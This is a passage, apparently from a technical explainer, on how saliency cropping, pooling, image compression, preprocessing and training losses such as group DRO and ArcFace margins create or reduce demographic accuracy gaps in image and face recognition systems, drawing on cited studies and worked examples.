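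The result for gender resembles the example of the two squares. Photographs of women tended to have higher maximum saliency scores than photographs of men, perhaps because make-up increases contrast, but there was no similar difference in the median scores. A rule based on the median might have removed most of the preference for women, although nobody tested one. In some photographs, the highest score was on a logo or text rather than on a face.

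An independent audit found that cropping programs from different companies favored different faces in the same pictures. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, tested programs from Twitter, Google and Apple on 3,000 pictures. Each picture contained two faces, one above the other, from a research collection with controlled lighting and neutral expressions. In the 500 pictures that paired a Black woman with a white woman, Twitter's program kept the white woman 409 times, while Apple's kept the Black woman 396 times. The programs differed in training data as well as design, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

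Prabhu and colleagues warn that changing the lighting, the background or the shape of the picture could radically change these counts. Prabhu had seen this in 2020, when Twitter's program favoured Black faces in an informal test of 92 pictures made from the same face collection with plain white backgrounds. The size and even the direction of any preference therefore hold only for a particular picture format.

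They also gave the programs 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, with company logos in the background. Twitter's preview focused on the woman's body instead of her face in 138 of them. In the examples they examined, the highest score was on a logo or an accessory, and that one value determined the crop. One bad region can cause a false alarm under max pooling in a similar way. Yee and colleagues found crops away from the head in at most 3 of 100 celebrity photographs of each gender. The red-carpet set contained no men, so it doesn't show whether women fared worse than men.

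### Argmax bias

Argmax is the mathematical term for the position of the largest value. Yee and colleagues use "argmax bias" to describe how always choosing this position amplifies small differences. If two faces in a picture score 0.51 and 0.49, the program always shows the first, so everyone who sees the picture in their feed sees the same person. For a popular picture, that may be millions of people. If the program instead chose at random in proportion to the scores, the second face would appear in 49 percent of previews.

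An invented example shows what this could do to a preference between groups. Suppose the white face scores 0.51 and the Black face 0.49 in 54 of 100 pictures, and the scores are the other way round in the remaining 46. Picking the maximum shows the white face 54 percent of the time. Sampling shows it

0.54 × 0.51 + 0.46 × 0.49 = 0.501,

or 50.1 percent of the time, so the preference nearly disappears. If the scores were 0.8 and 0.2 instead, sampling would still show the white face 52.4 percent of the time. The benefit of sampling therefore depends on how close the scores usually are. Yee and colleagues report that scores for different people in a picture usually differ only slightly, but they left the measurement of argmax bias to later work.

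With sampling, the same photograph could have a different preview each time, and some previews would center on an unimportant spot. Another option is to crop around the average position of the highest-scoring points, but if a photograph has one face on each side, the crop could show the empty space between them.

Yee and colleagues recommended replacing automatic cropping with a method that gives users more control. Even a program that chose every group equally often would decide how people appeared in their own posts. In March 2021, Twitter began testing previews that showed photographs of standard proportions in full, and by May it had introduced them for everyone. Twitter concluded that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people".

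The case is only indirect evidence about classifiers. When a picture shows two people, neither is the correct one to keep, so a 54 to 46 split is not an accuracy gap. The network might have predicted human gaze accurately and reproduced a preference already present in the eye-movement data it was trained on. Yee and colleagues did not examine that possibility.

Picking the highest-scoring point also differs from max pooling. Max pooling passes on the largest value without its exact position, and the network's weights adapt to this during training. Twitter's program ran its rule after the network had produced its scores, and kept only the position of the highest one. Twitter could have changed that rule without retraining the network.

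### Tests that change the pooling

Pooling is the least tested of the design choices that might cause accuracy gaps. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared maximum and average pooling in otherwise identical image classifiers and reported accuracy for each group of people.

In *FineFACE*, Manzoor and Rattani (2024) trained a gender classifier on FairFace and replaced its final max pooling with average pooling and with two methods that record how features vary together. Max pooling was 1 to 1.4 percent more accurate than the alternatives. The paper reports accuracy by race and gender for other comparisons but only overall accuracy for this one, so it doesn't show whether the gain went to groups that were already ahead or to those that were behind.

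In pathology, a study by Vaidya and colleagues on demographic bias in diagnosis included three methods of combining the regions of a slide, which are listed in its code, *CPATH demographics*, as ABMIL, CLAM and TransMIL. All three use attention to weight each region, so comparing them does not test the maximum against a plain average.

Two other studies involve pooling but do not isolate its effect on accuracy. *Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)* (2024) suggests that pooling can lose information relevant to fairness, but its experiment on CelebA swapped whole types of layer. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) uses a second classifier to predict people's age, race and gender from a network's features, and compares averaging the features with keeping only some positions. The choice affected the results in early layers but made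 little difference in deep ones. This experiment measures how well a person's group can be predicted from the features, not whether accuracy differs between groups.

Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, tested four methods, including maximum and average pooling, and measured differences in error rates between demographic groups. But they used student records to predict who would fail or drop out of a course, so the study does not test an image classifier.

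Good evidence from chest X-rays shows that pooling can hide small signs of disease. If a lesion changes only one of an image's 196 patches, averaging all the patches reduces the change to about 0.5 percent of its original size. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained vision transformers without changing their weights. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they added tiny marks or blurs to X-rays, classifiers that used the transformers' standard summary of the whole image scored between 0.500 and 0.524. Classifiers that pooled only the altered patches from the same run of the network scored close to 1. A convolutional network also failed when it summarised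 the whole image.

The researchers then used 3,543 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. The typical calcification filled 0.07 percent of the image. With the whole-image summary, AUC was up to 0.243 lower for small lesions than for large ones of the same type. Pooling only the patches inside each box gave an AUC of at least 0.899 for every network and type of lesion.

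The boxes make the task much easier, because in practice a program would first have to find the lesion. The results are also grouped by lesion size rather than by patient group. Pooling could cause an accuracy gap between groups of patients in this way only if one group's lesions were smaller on average when the X-ray was taken, as they might be in people who attend screening early.

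## Input preprocessing: JPEG compression in face recognition

Pooling discards detail inside the network, while preprocessing discards it before the network receives the image. An engineer who stores faces as JPEG files chooses how much detail to give up to save space. In the main experiment on this choice, strong compression made face recognition less accurate for everyone, and the loss was greatest for people with darker skin, even though the training set had equal numbers of people from four racial groups. A 2026 study found that the gap also depends heavily on the file format, even when the files are the same size. (Compressing a photograph is separate from compressing the network itself, for example by removing some of its weights.)

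### How JPEG saves space

A digital photograph usually has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. JPEG converts these into one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which record how far the pixel leans towards blue and towards red. The brightness is a weighted sum:

Y = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

People notice small differences in brightness more easily than small differences in colour. The next step, chroma subsampling, therefore keeps all the brightness values but only one pair of colour values for each two-by-two block of pixels. This reduces the block from 4 × 3 = 12 numbers to 4 + 2 = 6. Engineers call this setting 4:2:0 and call the setting that keeps all the colour values 4:4:4.

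JPEG then cuts each grid of values into eight-by-eight blocks and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a plain tone to fine checks. The strength of each pattern is called its coefficient. The software divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. To rebuild the picture, it multiplies that number by the step size. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 20 becomes 1 and is restored as 16, but a coefficient of 6 becomes 0 and its pattern disappears. A quality setting of up to 100 controls the step sizes. In the widely used libjpeg software, most steps at quality 5 are about a hundred times as large as at quality 95.

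Rounding could erase more detail from dark skin than from light skin, though this mechanism has not been established. Suppose a crease is 10 percent darker than the skin around it. The difference is 20 on skin with a brightness of 200, but only 6 on skin with a brightness of 60. If the coefficients differ in the same proportion, rounding them to the nearest multiple of 16 keeps a trace of the crease on the light skin and removes it from the dark skin.

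### Face recognition at four quality levels

Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022), in *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, trained networks with the ArcFace loss on two datasets. VGGFace2, which Dooley and colleagues also used, contains about 9,000 people and is racially imbalanced. BUPT-Balanced contains 28,000 people, 7,000 in each of four groups (African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian). The researchers tested the networks on photographs from a third dataset, Racial Faces in the Wild, compressed to JPEG quality 5, 10, 15 or 95. They chose the three low levels because image quality falls most steeply there.

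The researchers sorted the test faces into 21 groups by visible features instead of race: eyelids, nose, lips, hair type, hair colour, and skin type on a six-step scale. For each group, they tested the network on 6,000 pairs of photographs. Half the pairs showed the same person twice, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The table shows accuracy by skin type for the network trained on the balanced collection without compression.

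| Skin type | Original photographs | Quality 95 | Quality 15 | Quality 10 | Quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 92.9% | 92.9% | 86.9% | 84.7% | 72.4% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 94.1% | 86.1% | 81.0% | 67.1% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 87.7% | 83.5% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 86.0% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| 6 (darkest) | 94.8% | 94.9% | 86.6% | 79.4% | 61.8% |

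On the original photographs, the network was more accurate on the two darkest skin types than on types 1, 3 and 4, but at JPEG quality 5 it was least accurate on those two. Accuracy fell by about 35 points for type 5 and by 20 points for type 1. The network and the test pairs stayed the same, so the compression must have caused the reversal. The photographs may still explain why accuracy fell more for darker skin, for instance if those faces had less contrast to begin with.

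The large differences appear only under extreme compression, such as quality 5, which few people would use to store an ordinary photograph. Quality 95 made no noticeable difference, and at quality 15 the darkest skin types were still within a point of types 1 and 3.

Faces with curly hair, full lips or monolid eyes also had large losses in accuracy at quality 5. These groups overlap, so the losses are not separate effects that can be added up. For example, someone with curly hair and dark skin counts in both groups.

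Training on compressed photographs helped every group but did not reliably narrow the gaps. When both the training and the test photographs were compressed to JPEG quality 5, accuracy rose from 60.3 to 77.0 percent for skin type 5 and from 68.5 to 85.9 percent for type 2, so the gap between them grew from 8.1 to 9.0 points. The gap between types 1 and 6 shrank from 10.7 to 1.9 points. The standard deviation of accuracy across all 21 groups barely changed at quality 5, from 3.85 to 3.81 points, but fell from 3.58 to 2.61 points at quality 10. Accuracy for people with curly hair, the lowest of any group at quality 5, rose from 59.5 to 73.3 percent.

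Training on racially balanced data did not prevent the damage from strong compression. At quality 5, the false match rate for pairs involving skin type 5 rose by an average of 16.1 points with one training collection and 17.7 with the other, though the paper's text and figure captions are inconsistent about which figure belongs to the balanced collection. In a separate test at quality 75, which is closer to everyday use, switching to the balanced collection raised average accuracy and made it more even across groups, and both effects were larger than those of changing the compression. This supports the view that training data matter more than compression under normal conditions, although the two collections also differed in size and the networks in depth.

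### Keeping all the colour

Yucer and colleagues then repeated the quality 5 experiments without chroma subsampling. The false match rate fell for every phenotype group and varied less between groups, though most of the spread remained. Its standard deviation across groups fell from 3.91 to 3.28 with VGGFace2, and from 0.91 to 0.81 with BUPT-Balanced and compressed training photographs. The abstract gives the first of these changes, about 16 percent, as an improvement in the false match rate, but it is a reduction in the spread between groups.

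Researchers have recommended dropping chroma subsampling to reduce racial bias, and suggest that the loss of colour information harms accuracy more for people with darker skin. At the same quality setting, a file that keeps all the colour has twice as many numbers to compress and will usually be larger, so some of the benefit may come from storing more data. A fairer comparison would match the file sizes by giving the subsampled version a higher quality setting. If the full-colour version still had smaller accuracy gaps between groups, colour would be the likely reason.

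### Compression by neural networks

Neural compression replaces JPEG's fixed steps with two trained networks. An encoder turns the photograph into a short list of numbers, which the software rounds and stores, and a decoder rebuilds a picture from them. Training reduces

distortion + λ × number of bits

where distortion measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, and the engineer sets λ to decide how much each bit costs. When bits are scarce, the decoder has to fill in much of the face from what it learned in training.

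*Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such models on 64-by-64-pixel faces. At the lowest rates, about 0.02 bits per pixel, a face takes up only 82 bits, or roughly 10 bytes. African faces came out visibly lighter. Two standard measures of distortion, PSNR and SSIM, were nearly identical across racial groups, so an engineer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

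The researchers trained classifiers to label features such as skin type and eye type, then compared their accuracy on the rebuilt faces of different racial groups. As the number of bits fell, accuracy dropped most for African faces on skin type and for Asian faces on eye type. The compressor's design affected which loss was worse. Diffusion models, which rebuild a picture by removing noise in stages, had the largest gaps for skin type and the smallest for eye type. The one model trained as a generative adversarial network, in which a second network is trained to distinguish rebuilt pictures from real ones, had the opposite pattern.

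Qiu and colleagues asked people to label some of the pictures because a classifier can be wrong about a blurry face. People's accuracy on the skin type of African faces also fell, by 32 percent, which confirms that the compressor had changed the faces, but the classifier's accuracy fell further. When the researchers blurred the original photographs without compressing them, the classifier assigned more than 30 percent of African faces to a much lighter skin type, compared with at most 6 percent of other faces. A gap measured with the classifier therefore reflects both damage to the pictures and the classifier's own errors on blurry faces.

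Changing the training data had mixed effects. Training on FaceARG, a racially balanced collection, reduced the gap at moderate compression but not below about 0.1 bits per pixel. Training on FairFace, another such collection, did not reduce the gap and sometimes widened it. Even a compressor trained only on African faces lightened some of them, while one trained only on African faces with the darkest skin type preserved skin colour much better. According to the researchers, a compressor is biased toward the most common appearance in its training data, so equal numbers by race are not enough if skin types within a race are unevenly represented. They tested whether features survive compression but did not measure how well a system recognises the people afterwards.

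### A face in one kilobyte

Identity documents can store a face image in a printed barcode, which may leave less than a kilobyte for the image. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, compared ten existing compression methods with two of their own for the face recognition company Innovatrics. They held every method to the same size limit, either 1,024 or 512 bytes, so unequal file sizes don't distort the comparison. An uncompressed colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, the size they used for most tests, takes up 37,632 bytes.

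The table shows equal error rates for four ethnic groups in Color FERET, a collection of studio portraits, with images compressed to 1,024 bytes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. The results are for EdgeFace-XS, the weakest of the four main recognition networks tested.

| Format | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black | Largest gap (points) |
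|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.87% | 0.98% | 0.7 |
| WebP | 0.48% | 0.53% | 1.27% | 1.42% | 0.9 |
| JPEG | 0.86% | 1.40% | 1.68% | 2.30% | 1.4 |
| JPEG 2000 | 5.19% | 7.43% | 7.67% | 9.85% | 4.7 |

The ranking of the groups stayed the same, and error rates stayed low except with JPEG 2000. JPEG 2000, which uses a different mathematical transform from JPEG, raised the error rate by 8.9 percentage points for Black people and 4.9 points for white people. Black people's error rate was 3.5 times white people's before compression and 1.9 times afterwards, but the gap in percentage points widened because errors became much more common in both groups.

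At 512 bytes, the choice of format mattered more. With a stronger recognition network based on ArcFace, the largest gap between ethnic groups was 12.3 points for JPEG, 9.9 for JPEG 2000 and 0.6 for WebP. The photographs, network and size limit were the same for all three formats, which is strong evidence that preprocessing alone can create a large accuracy gap. Switching to WebP would also help everyone, because JPEG's overall error rate at this size was 33.4 percent. Innovatrics' own larger model had a gap of 0.5 points, close to WebP's.

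The skin tone results are less reliable. They come from AI-Solutions-KK, a collection of everyday photographs of 105 people. Software estimated their skin tone, age and sex, whereas Color FERET came with labels for sex, age and ethnicity. The skin tone software makes different errors on different tones, and the three darkest groups contain only four, seven and five people. On three recognition networks, JPEG 2000 made the skin tone gap 11 to 20 times as large as without compression. But when Hurtik and Sochor resampled the people to estimate the uncertainty, the range for the ArcFace network was 4.5 to 46.6 times. Errors also did not rise steadily with darker skin, and the darkest group was among the easiest to recognise.

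The poor results for JPEG 2000 also depend on its settings. In another part of the study, using small greyscale pictures with a blurred background reduced its average error rate on Color FERET from 2.76 to 0.45 percent. Colour had been taking up much of the file space. The group comparison used colour pictures, so the gap might be much smaller in greyscale. For most of the newer formats, removing colour saved little space and did not reduce errors. The study did not compare 4:2:0 with 4:4:4 in a single format, so it doesn't show whether chroma subsampling affects the gap between groups.

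The two studies of face recognition disagree about false matches. In the 2022 experiments, compression raised them most for pairs with darker skin. Hurtik and Sochor found that compression hardly changed the differences in false matches between ethnic groups. This held even for JPEG 2000, which mainly added failures to recognise the right person. One reason may be that Hurtik and Sochor reset the threshold for each format so that 1 percent of all pairs of different people still matched. An operator who keeps the old threshold after switching to smaller files may get a different result.

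### Illumination, X-ray settings and random cropping

Software can brighten or darken a photograph after it is taken, but it can't restore skin detail lost to overexposure. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied police photographs of white and African American women. When a recognition network compared two photographs of the same woman, it gave African American women higher similarity scores on average, so white women were at greater risk of a false rejection. Some of the white women's photographs were badly overexposed.

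Pangelinan and colleagues measured the gap as the difference between the two groups' score distributions relative to their spread. It shrank by 46.8 percent when they selected the 1,000 pairs in each group whose two photographs had the most similar brightness, and by 57.6 percent when they selected pairs with a wider mix of light and dark tones across the face. Average scores rose for both groups. But the researchers chose among existing photographs and did not change any processing setting. Photographs with similar brightness might also be alike in other ways, for instance because they were taken closer together in time. The result supports controlling exposure at the camera and retaking bad photographs, but it does not show that software can correct them.

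In X-rays, the engineer has more control over brightness. A detector records more levels than a screen can show, so the software spreads a limited range of them, called the window width, from black to white. With 256 shades, two tissues that differ by 40 levels appear about 10 shades apart in a window of 1,000 levels, but only about 5 shades apart in a window of 2,000. The engineer can change the window if the original recording still exists. The field of view, or how much of the body the image covers, is mostly fixed when the X-ray is taken, since software can crop the image but can't add what lies outside it.

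Networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that body-mass index alone predicted race hardly better than guessing (an AUC of 0.55). Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, linked two image settings, window width and field of view, to the networks' predictions of race and to racial differences in diagnosis. Correcting for such technical differences, without using the patient's race, reduced the gap in underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely declaring a patient healthy. Part of the gap therefore came from how hospitals made and processed the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that cropping X-rays to the lungs reduced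 the information about race while preserving diagnostic accuracy. However, removing that information does not by itself make accuracy more equal.

Random cropping is entirely the engineer's choice. It is a form of data augmentation, which alters the training pictures so that the network sees more variety. The standard version cuts out a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8 percent of its area, and enlarges it. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that this raises average accuracy on ImageNet but lowers accuracy on some classes by up to 20 percentage points. Those classes are kinds of object, not demographic groups, so the finding shows only that a setting can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some classes.

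*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of that harm to the labels. An ImageNet picture may show several objects but have only one official label. For the 50 classes that lost the most accuracy, strong cropping lowered it by an average of 5 points under the official labels, but by only 1 point when any reasonable answer counted as correct. Some of the confusion was real, because a small crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel, and the network then learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel.

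Balestriero and colleagues turned off cropping for the classes it harmed, such as "wheel", but this did not help. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the classes that the network was wrongly choosing, such as "car", and raised average accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5 percent.

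## Loss functions: average loss, worst-group loss and margins

Random cropping can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some classes. Training on an average loss can have the same effect on a group of people, even if both groups have the same number of images. Suppose a classifier gives each portrait a score from 0 to 1 and labels the person "over 60" if the score is above a threshold. The correct threshold is 0.4 for group A and 0.6 for group B, but the classifier must use one threshold for both. Between 0.4 and 0.6, each hundredth of the scale contains 1 percent of A's portraits and half a percent of B's. Raising the threshold by 0.01 in this range therefore adds 1 percentage point to A's error rate and takes half a point off B's.

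| Threshold | Error, A | Error, B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.467 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.600 | 20% | 0% | 10% |

Minimising the average error puts the threshold at 0.4, where B has all the errors. Minimising the error of the worse-off group puts it at about 0.467, where the gap disappears but the average error is higher, because A gains more errors than B loses. The data make some errors unavoidable with a single threshold, but the loss determines how they are divided between the groups.

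### Training on the worst group's loss

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses instead of the average loss over all images. They call this group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The program keeps a weight for each group, which sets how much that group's loss affects each adjustment to the network. At each step it multiplies the group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 0.7, a step size of 1 gives new weights of 0.38 and 0.62, so the second group has more influence. The program needs each image's group label during training but not afterwards.

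The researchers tested group DRO on two image datasets with spurious correlations. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds were on water and 95 percent of the landbirds were on land, so a network could classify most training images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. For CelebA, the network had to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Each combination of bird and background, or of hair colour and gender, was a group, so each dataset had four groups.

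The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test images for a pretrained ResNet-50.

| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Average accuracy stayed between 91.8 and 97.4 percent in all of these tests, so it barely reflected the failures. Blond men, the worst group in CelebA, make up 0.85 percent of the training images. If their share of the test images is similar, misclassifying 58.9 percent of them lowers average accuracy by only half a percentage point.

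With standard settings, group DRO did not help on CelebA, because the network classified every training image correctly. Every group's training loss, including the largest, was close to zero, so training had almost nothing left to correct. The network had fitted the blond men in the training set without learning to recognise blond hair on other men. Sagawa and colleagues describe the same failure on Waterbirds, but their figures show an improvement there from 60.0 to 76.9 percent.

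Group DRO worked much better when the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training images perfectly. They either made the weight decay stronger than usual, by 10,000 times for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA, or ended training after one pass through the images. The network then had to get some training images wrong, and the loss determined which ones. With the average loss, it misclassified most of the worst group even in training. With group DRO and strong weight decay, it classified 93.4 percent of the worst CelebA group correctly in training and 86.7 percent in testing. The effect of weight decay on worst-group accuracy therefore depends on the loss. On CelebA, stronger weight decay more than doubled that accuracy with group DRO but slightly lowered it with the average loss.

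Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds, with group DRO and strong weight decay, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's number of training images and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. If all groups are the same size, the same amount is added to each group's loss, so the adjustment has no effect.

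### Is a worst-group loss better than equal sampling?

A simpler remedy keeps the average loss but draws training images from every group equally often. After tuning, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 percent on Waterbirds and 83.3 percent on CelebA, compared with 63.7 and 47.8 percent for the plain average loss and 91.4 and 88.9 percent for group DRO. Correcting the imbalance between groups therefore achieved about seven eighths of group DRO's gain over the plain average loss on these two skewed datasets, and the remaining differences are no more than about two standard errors. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) also cites work that found no strong evidence of an advantage for robust optimisation over simple methods.

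In theory, weighting can't always replace a worst-group loss. In the threshold example, the best threshold is 0.4 if an error on B counts less than twice as much as an error on A, and 0.6 if it counts more than twice as much. At exactly twice, every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 gives the same total, so the weighted loss doesn't favour 0.467 over the others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, some weighting always has the worst-group solution among its best solutions. Neural network losses are not convex, so such a weighting may not exist. In one small counterexample, the worst-group solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

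Both remedies require group labels, though the labels can be imprecise. Group DRO still reached 78.9 percent worst-group accuracy on CelebA when it was trained with a label for lipstick in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as glasses.

### Larger networks and rare groups

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), a follow-up led by Sagawa, varied the size of the network while giving images from rare groups more weight. Once a network was large enough to fit every training image, making it larger could increase its error on rare groups even though its average error fell.

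Their explanation is that a large network can fit every training image by learning a rule and memorising the exceptions, and that training favours the rule with fewer exceptions. In Waterbirds, a rule based on the background has exceptions in 5 percent of the images, or about 240. Suppose a rule based on the bird has exceptions in 10 percent, or about 480, because some birds are hard to make out. The network will then tend to learn the background rule and memorise its 240 exceptions, which doesn't help it classify new pictures of waterbirds on land. Giving those 240 images more weight doesn't help either, because the network already classifies them correctly.

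If half of each kind of bird were on each background, the background rule would have about 2,400 exceptions, and learning to recognize the bird would be the easier solution. In simulations where the misleading clue was right only half of the time, the effect of model size did reverse, and larger models had a lower worst-group error. Discarding images from the larger groups also reduced the worst-group error far more than giving rare groups more weight did. But a CelebA set balanced this way, with 1,387 images in each of the four groups, would contain only about 3 percent of the original images.

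Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained networks on the plain average loss and varied their width, depth, architecture and pretraining. Larger networks did at least as well on the worst group in every setting, and larger pretrained networks did consistently better on Waterbirds. The two findings are compatible, because a small network trained on the average loss often does badly on rare groups already and has little accuracy to lose. Size is therefore a risk mainly when the data contain a misleading clue, the groups are very unequal and the engineer compensates by weighting. These findings are not a reason to avoid large networks when the groups and labels are balanced.

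### How a margin loss works

ArcFace, the most common margin loss in the face experiments above, demands more than a correct answer on the training images. It treats a photograph's features as a direction in space and gives each person in the training set a central direction. If θ is the angle between the photograph and the right person's centre, and θ_c is its angle to another person's centre, the loss is

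−log [ e^(s × cos(θ + m)) ÷ ( e^(s × cos(θ + m)) + sum over all other people of e^(s × cos θ_c) ) ]

The margin m, typically 0.5 radians (about 28.6 degrees), makes the loss treat the angle to the correct person as larger than it is. The scale s, typically 64, makes the loss very sensitive to small differences. *ArcFace* (Deng, 2018) points out that the margin corresponds exactly to a distance along the surface of a sphere.

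Suppose a photograph is 45 degrees from the right person's centre and 70 degrees from the only other person's centre. Without a margin, the two cosines are 0.707 and 0.342, and the loss is practically zero. With the margin, the first angle counts as 73.6 degrees and its cosine is 0.282, so the loss is about 3.9 even though the network identifies the person correctly. If training brings the photograph to within 35 degrees of the right person's centre, the loss falls to about 0.001.

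A single margin sets the same requirement for everyone. If one group's photographs vary more in pose, hairstyle or lighting, more of them will be far from their centres after training, and a shared threshold for accepting a match will reject that group's photographs more often. An engineer can try to correct this by giving that group a larger margin.

### Several losses on the same balanced faces

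Linghu and colleagues used the balanced photographs and two backbone depths from their ArcFace comparison to test other ways of training. Their own method adds a contrastive loss to ArcFace. ArcFace compares a photograph with people's central directions, while the contrastive loss compares photographs directly with each other, as a passport gate does. A gate's false matches come from the most similar pairs of strangers. The version called DeSCon-Hard pushes each photograph away from the ten most similar photographs of other people from the same ethnic group in the batch.

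The table shows results on Racial Faces in the Wild, with a single threshold for all four groups. MixFairFace mixes the features of different people during training, and AdaFace adapts the margin to the quality of each image. The average difference equals the study's inequality figure for false rejections multiplied by twice the average rate.

| Method | Backbone | Genuine pairs rejected | Average difference between two groups (points) | Inequality in false matches (0 to 1) |
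|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | smaller | 25.9% | 7.0 | 0.64 |
| ArcFace | larger | 24.7% | 7.7 | 0.88 |
| DeSCon-Hard | smaller | 25.3% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| DeSCon-Hard | larger | 24.2% | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| MixFairFace | smaller | 22.8% | 3.9 | 0.76 |
| MixFairFace | larger | 24.4% | 5.7 | 0.58 |
| AdaFace | smaller | 21.7% | 5.2 | 0.94 |

With ArcFace, the larger backbone looked fairer by the spread of accuracy, but its false rejections and false matches were both less evenly distributed across groups. The false-rejection result is more reliable, because about a quarter of the genuine pairs were rejected, while the false-match figures probably come from only 11 errors. False rejections were also less even with the larger backbone on both other test sets.

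DeSCon-Hard reduced both kinds of inequality compared with plain ArcFace, with both backbones on all three test sets. This consistency is encouraging, but moving a single false match from one group to another could explain the drop from 0.64 to 0.58. MixFairFace had more even rejection rates than DeSCon-Hard in the table, but with the smaller backbone it accepted only 73.4 percent of genuine pairs on a harder benchmark, compared with 90.9 percent for ArcFace. AdaFace rejected the fewest genuine pairs but had the most uneven false matches. So even with the same balanced photographs and backbone, the training method changed the average difference in rejection rates from 7.0 to 3.9 points, and the fairest method depended on the type of error.

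### Gains that disappear for new people

A loss acts only on the images used in training, so equal errors on those images may not mean equal errors on new ones. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues tested this on CelebA in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021). Women made up 56 percent of the people in their training set, but the networks were less accurate on women, so the researchers gave women a larger margin. The table shows the results for ResNet-152.

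| Test photographs | Margin for women | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of people in the training set | standard | 89.0% | 82.7% | 6.3 |
| New photographs of people in the training set | larger | 87.5% | 86.1% | 1.4 |
| People not in the training set | standard | 94.9% | 90.7% | 4.2 |
| People not in the training set | larger | 93.8% | 85.7% | 8.1 |

The larger margin nearly closed the gap for people in the training set but almost doubled it for everyone else. The average angle between a photograph of a woman and her average features fell from 35.6 to 27.5 degrees for women in the training set and rose from 48.3 to 50.0 degrees for other women. Testing the network only on new photographs of people in the training set would therefore have made the larger margin look like a successful fix.

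As a side effect, the larger margin lowered accuracy on a collection with race labels by 2.6 points for Indian faces and 4.6 points for Asian faces, which already had the lowest accuracy. Cherepanova and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", where changing the network to suit groups divided one way makes it worse for groups divided another way.

They also tried a fairness penalty, which adds a multiple of the difference between men's and women's average losses to the usual loss:

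average loss + α × | men's loss − women's loss |

The penalty made results on the training images more equal across groups, but it hardly changed the gap between groups on images of new people. A worst-group loss had much the same effect. Applying the penalty to a separate set of images, held back from ordinary training, did not help either, because the network overfitted to that set too.

Removing gender information from the features narrowed the gap only by making recognition worse. Altering the features of men's photographs reduced the gap from 4.6 to 1.8 points, but accuracy dropped from 94.1 to 87.7 percent for men and from 89.5 to 85.9 percent for women. Altering the features of women's photographs instead widened the gap to 8.4 points. These results weaken the idea that SMAC_301, the network Dooley and colleagues found by search, was fairer because its features revealed less about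 gender.

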